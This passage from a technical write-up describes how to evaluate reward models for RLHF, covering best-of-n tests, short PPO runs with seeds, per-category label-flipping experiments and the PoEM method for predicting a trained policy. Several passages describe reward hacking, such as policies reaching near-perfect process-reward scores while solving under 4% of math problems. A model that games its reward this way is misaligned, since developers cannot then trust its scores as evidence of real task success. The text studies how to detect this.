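where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the i-th response has the highest score in a random group of n. With four responses and n = 2, the chances are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the expected mark falls as n grows, the reward model is giving its highest scores to bad responses, and PPO will probably find more of them.

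### Short training runs

Best-of-n can't show what happens once the policy starts to write new kinds of responses, so the developer should also test the last few candidate reward models in training runs. For each candidate, the developer should train one policy on each important category alone and another on the planned mixture, using the algorithm and KL penalty of the final run. Each single-category run should use as many prompts from its category as the mixture run does. Otherwise, a poor result in the mixture may only mean that the policy saw too few prompts from that category.

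An independent judge is even more important here, because the reward score alone can make a failing policy look successful. *Reward Under Attack* tested process reward models, which score a math solution step by step. Policies trained to maximise those scores got nearly perfect scores while solving less than 4% of the problems.

Each run needs repeating with different random seeds. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two reward models has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points with one run each, 1.6 points with three and 1 point with eight. Testing three candidates on both one category and the mixture, with three seeds each, takes 18 runs. If that is too many for a small team, it could start with one seed and repeat only the close comparisons.

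The table shows how to interpret the results for one category.

| Accuracy | Best-of-n | Trained alone | Trained in the mixture | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | Good | Good | The reward model suits the category | Use it |
| High | Good | Good | Bad | Cross-category effect | Check the score scales, the prompt shares and the other candidates' results |
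| High | Good | Bad | Bad | The scores are wrong on responses that appear during training, or too flat to train on | Check whether the reward score rose during training |
| High | Good | Bad | Good | Training on other categories helps, or chance | Repeat both runs |
| High | Bad | Not run | Not run | The test pairs differ from the policy's responses | Rebuild the test set |
| Low | Good | Good | Good | The errors are harmless, or the test labels are wrong | Reread the failed items |
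| Low | Bad | Not run | Not run | The reward model is poor at this category | Drop it |

In the third row, the reward score can be used to tell the two possible causes apart. If it rose while the judge's marks fell, the policy learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates. If it hardly rose, the reward model gave the policy too little to learn from.

Chat training might harm math even with perfect rewards, so a bad result in the mixture isn't always caused by the reward model. Comparing candidates helps to identify the cause. If math falls by 3 points in the mixture with every candidate, the developer should change the mixture. If it falls with only one candidate, that candidate's scores on the other categories are the likely cause. The developer can also score math and code prompts with a program and use the reward model only for chat and safety. If math still falls with one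 candidate and not with another, errors in the math scores can't be the reason.

### Flipping labels in one category at a time

This procedure helps a developer choose a reward model, but it doesn't explain why category scores failed under PPO in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They flipped labels in all categories at once. Flipping labels in one category at a time would produce reward models with different strengths, and would show whether errors in one category affect another.

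A small version needs two categories, for example math and chat. A gold reward model first labels all the training pairs. The researchers train three proxies from the same base model: one on the clean labels, one with 30% of the math labels flipped, and one with 30% of the chat labels flipped. They then train policies against each of the four rewards on three sets of prompts: math alone, chat alone, and an equal mixture. With five seeds for each combination, this makes 60 runs.

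The runs on math alone would show whether math accuracy predicts math results when no other category can interfere. If the proxy with flipped math labels has a lower NDR than the clean one, accuracy and NDR are linked within the category. Testing several levels of flipping would show how closely NDR follows accuracy. If NDR doesn't follow accuracy, the problem lies within the category, for instance because the policy's responses drift away from those in the test set.

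The runs on the mixture would show whether math errors harm chat. However, a reward model uses the same parameters for every category, so flipping math labels may also make its chat scores slightly worse. The runs on chat alone measure this side effect, which the researchers can then subtract:

```
spread to chat =   [NDR_chat(mixture, clean) - NDR_chat(mixture, math flipped)]
                 - [NDR_chat(alone,   clean) - NDR_chat(alone,   math flipped)]
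```

Suppose flipping the math labels lowers chat NDR from 0.85 to 0.65 in the mixture, and from 0.90 to 0.86 when the policy trains on chat alone. The reward model's poorer chat scores then account for 0.04 of the 0.20 drop in the mixture, and the remaining 0.16 is the effect of training on bad math scores. This interference is real if the figure stays clearly above zero when averaged over the seeds, but is run-to-run noise if it varies around zero. The researchers should also report the gains in gold reward, since small gains exaggerate differences in NDR.

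Label flips also shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores. Math would then count for less in the mixture and might do less harm to chat, which could hide interference. The researchers should repeat the mixed runs after rescaling the math scores to match their spread in the clean reward model. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much of the effect comes from scale and how much from wrong rankings.

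The design also needs more than one reward model per condition, because two models trained on the same flipped labels can differ by chance. Five policy runs against a single reward model would all share that model's peculiarities. With a fixed budget, it may be better to train five reward models per condition and one policy against each.

### Predicting the policy without training it

Instead of measuring how often a reward model is right, a developer could try to predict the policy it would train. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, propose a way to do this with policies that already exist. They need several policies trained from the same starting model on different rewards. They then approximate the policy for a new reward by combining the changes that training made to the old ones:

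```
log π_new(y|x)  =  log π₀(y|x)
                   +  sum over k of  a_k · [ log π_k(y|x) - log π₀(y|x) ]
                   +  a constant for each prompt
```

Here π₀ is the starting model, π_k is the k-th existing policy, and a_k is that policy's weight. The weights come from scoring a small set of sampled responses with the new reward model and fitting those scores to the terms in brackets. The combined policy can then generate responses immediately, although every existing policy has to run alongside the starting model. The formula is exact if the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and every policy is optimal for its reward under the same KL penalty.

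In tests with reward models and PPO, Hamidieh and colleagues combined several rewards into a new one, predicted the policy that training on it would produce, and compared the prediction with a policy trained on the new reward. The predicted policies achieved 78% to 108% of the trained policies' gain in reward. The researchers also used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. This prediction matched the trained policy's reward gain and was closer to that policy than the policy from a second training run was.

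Predictions are harder when the new reward isn't a combination of the old ones. The researchers compute a coverage score, which measures how well the existing policies' changes explain the new reward on responses not used for fitting. In tests that left out one reward at a time, 3 of 23 predictions with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage. A prediction failed if it achieved less than half the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was.

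These results don't yet show that *PoEM* can predict policy regret. The reward gains are measured with the new reward model's own scores, so *PoEM* could correctly predict a high score for a policy whose responses the reward model overrates. An independent judge would have to grade the predicted policy's responses in each category, as after a real training run. Most of the language experiments also used a policy with only 0.6 billion parameters.

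Two of the limits Hamidieh and colleagues describe are especially important for category results. The small set of sampled responses may not contain the rare ones that a reward model overrates, so a prediction could miss the worst failures even when coverage is high. They also kept the training prompts fixed and changed only the reward. Nobody has tested whether the results of training on math alone and on chat alone can predict the result of training on both.
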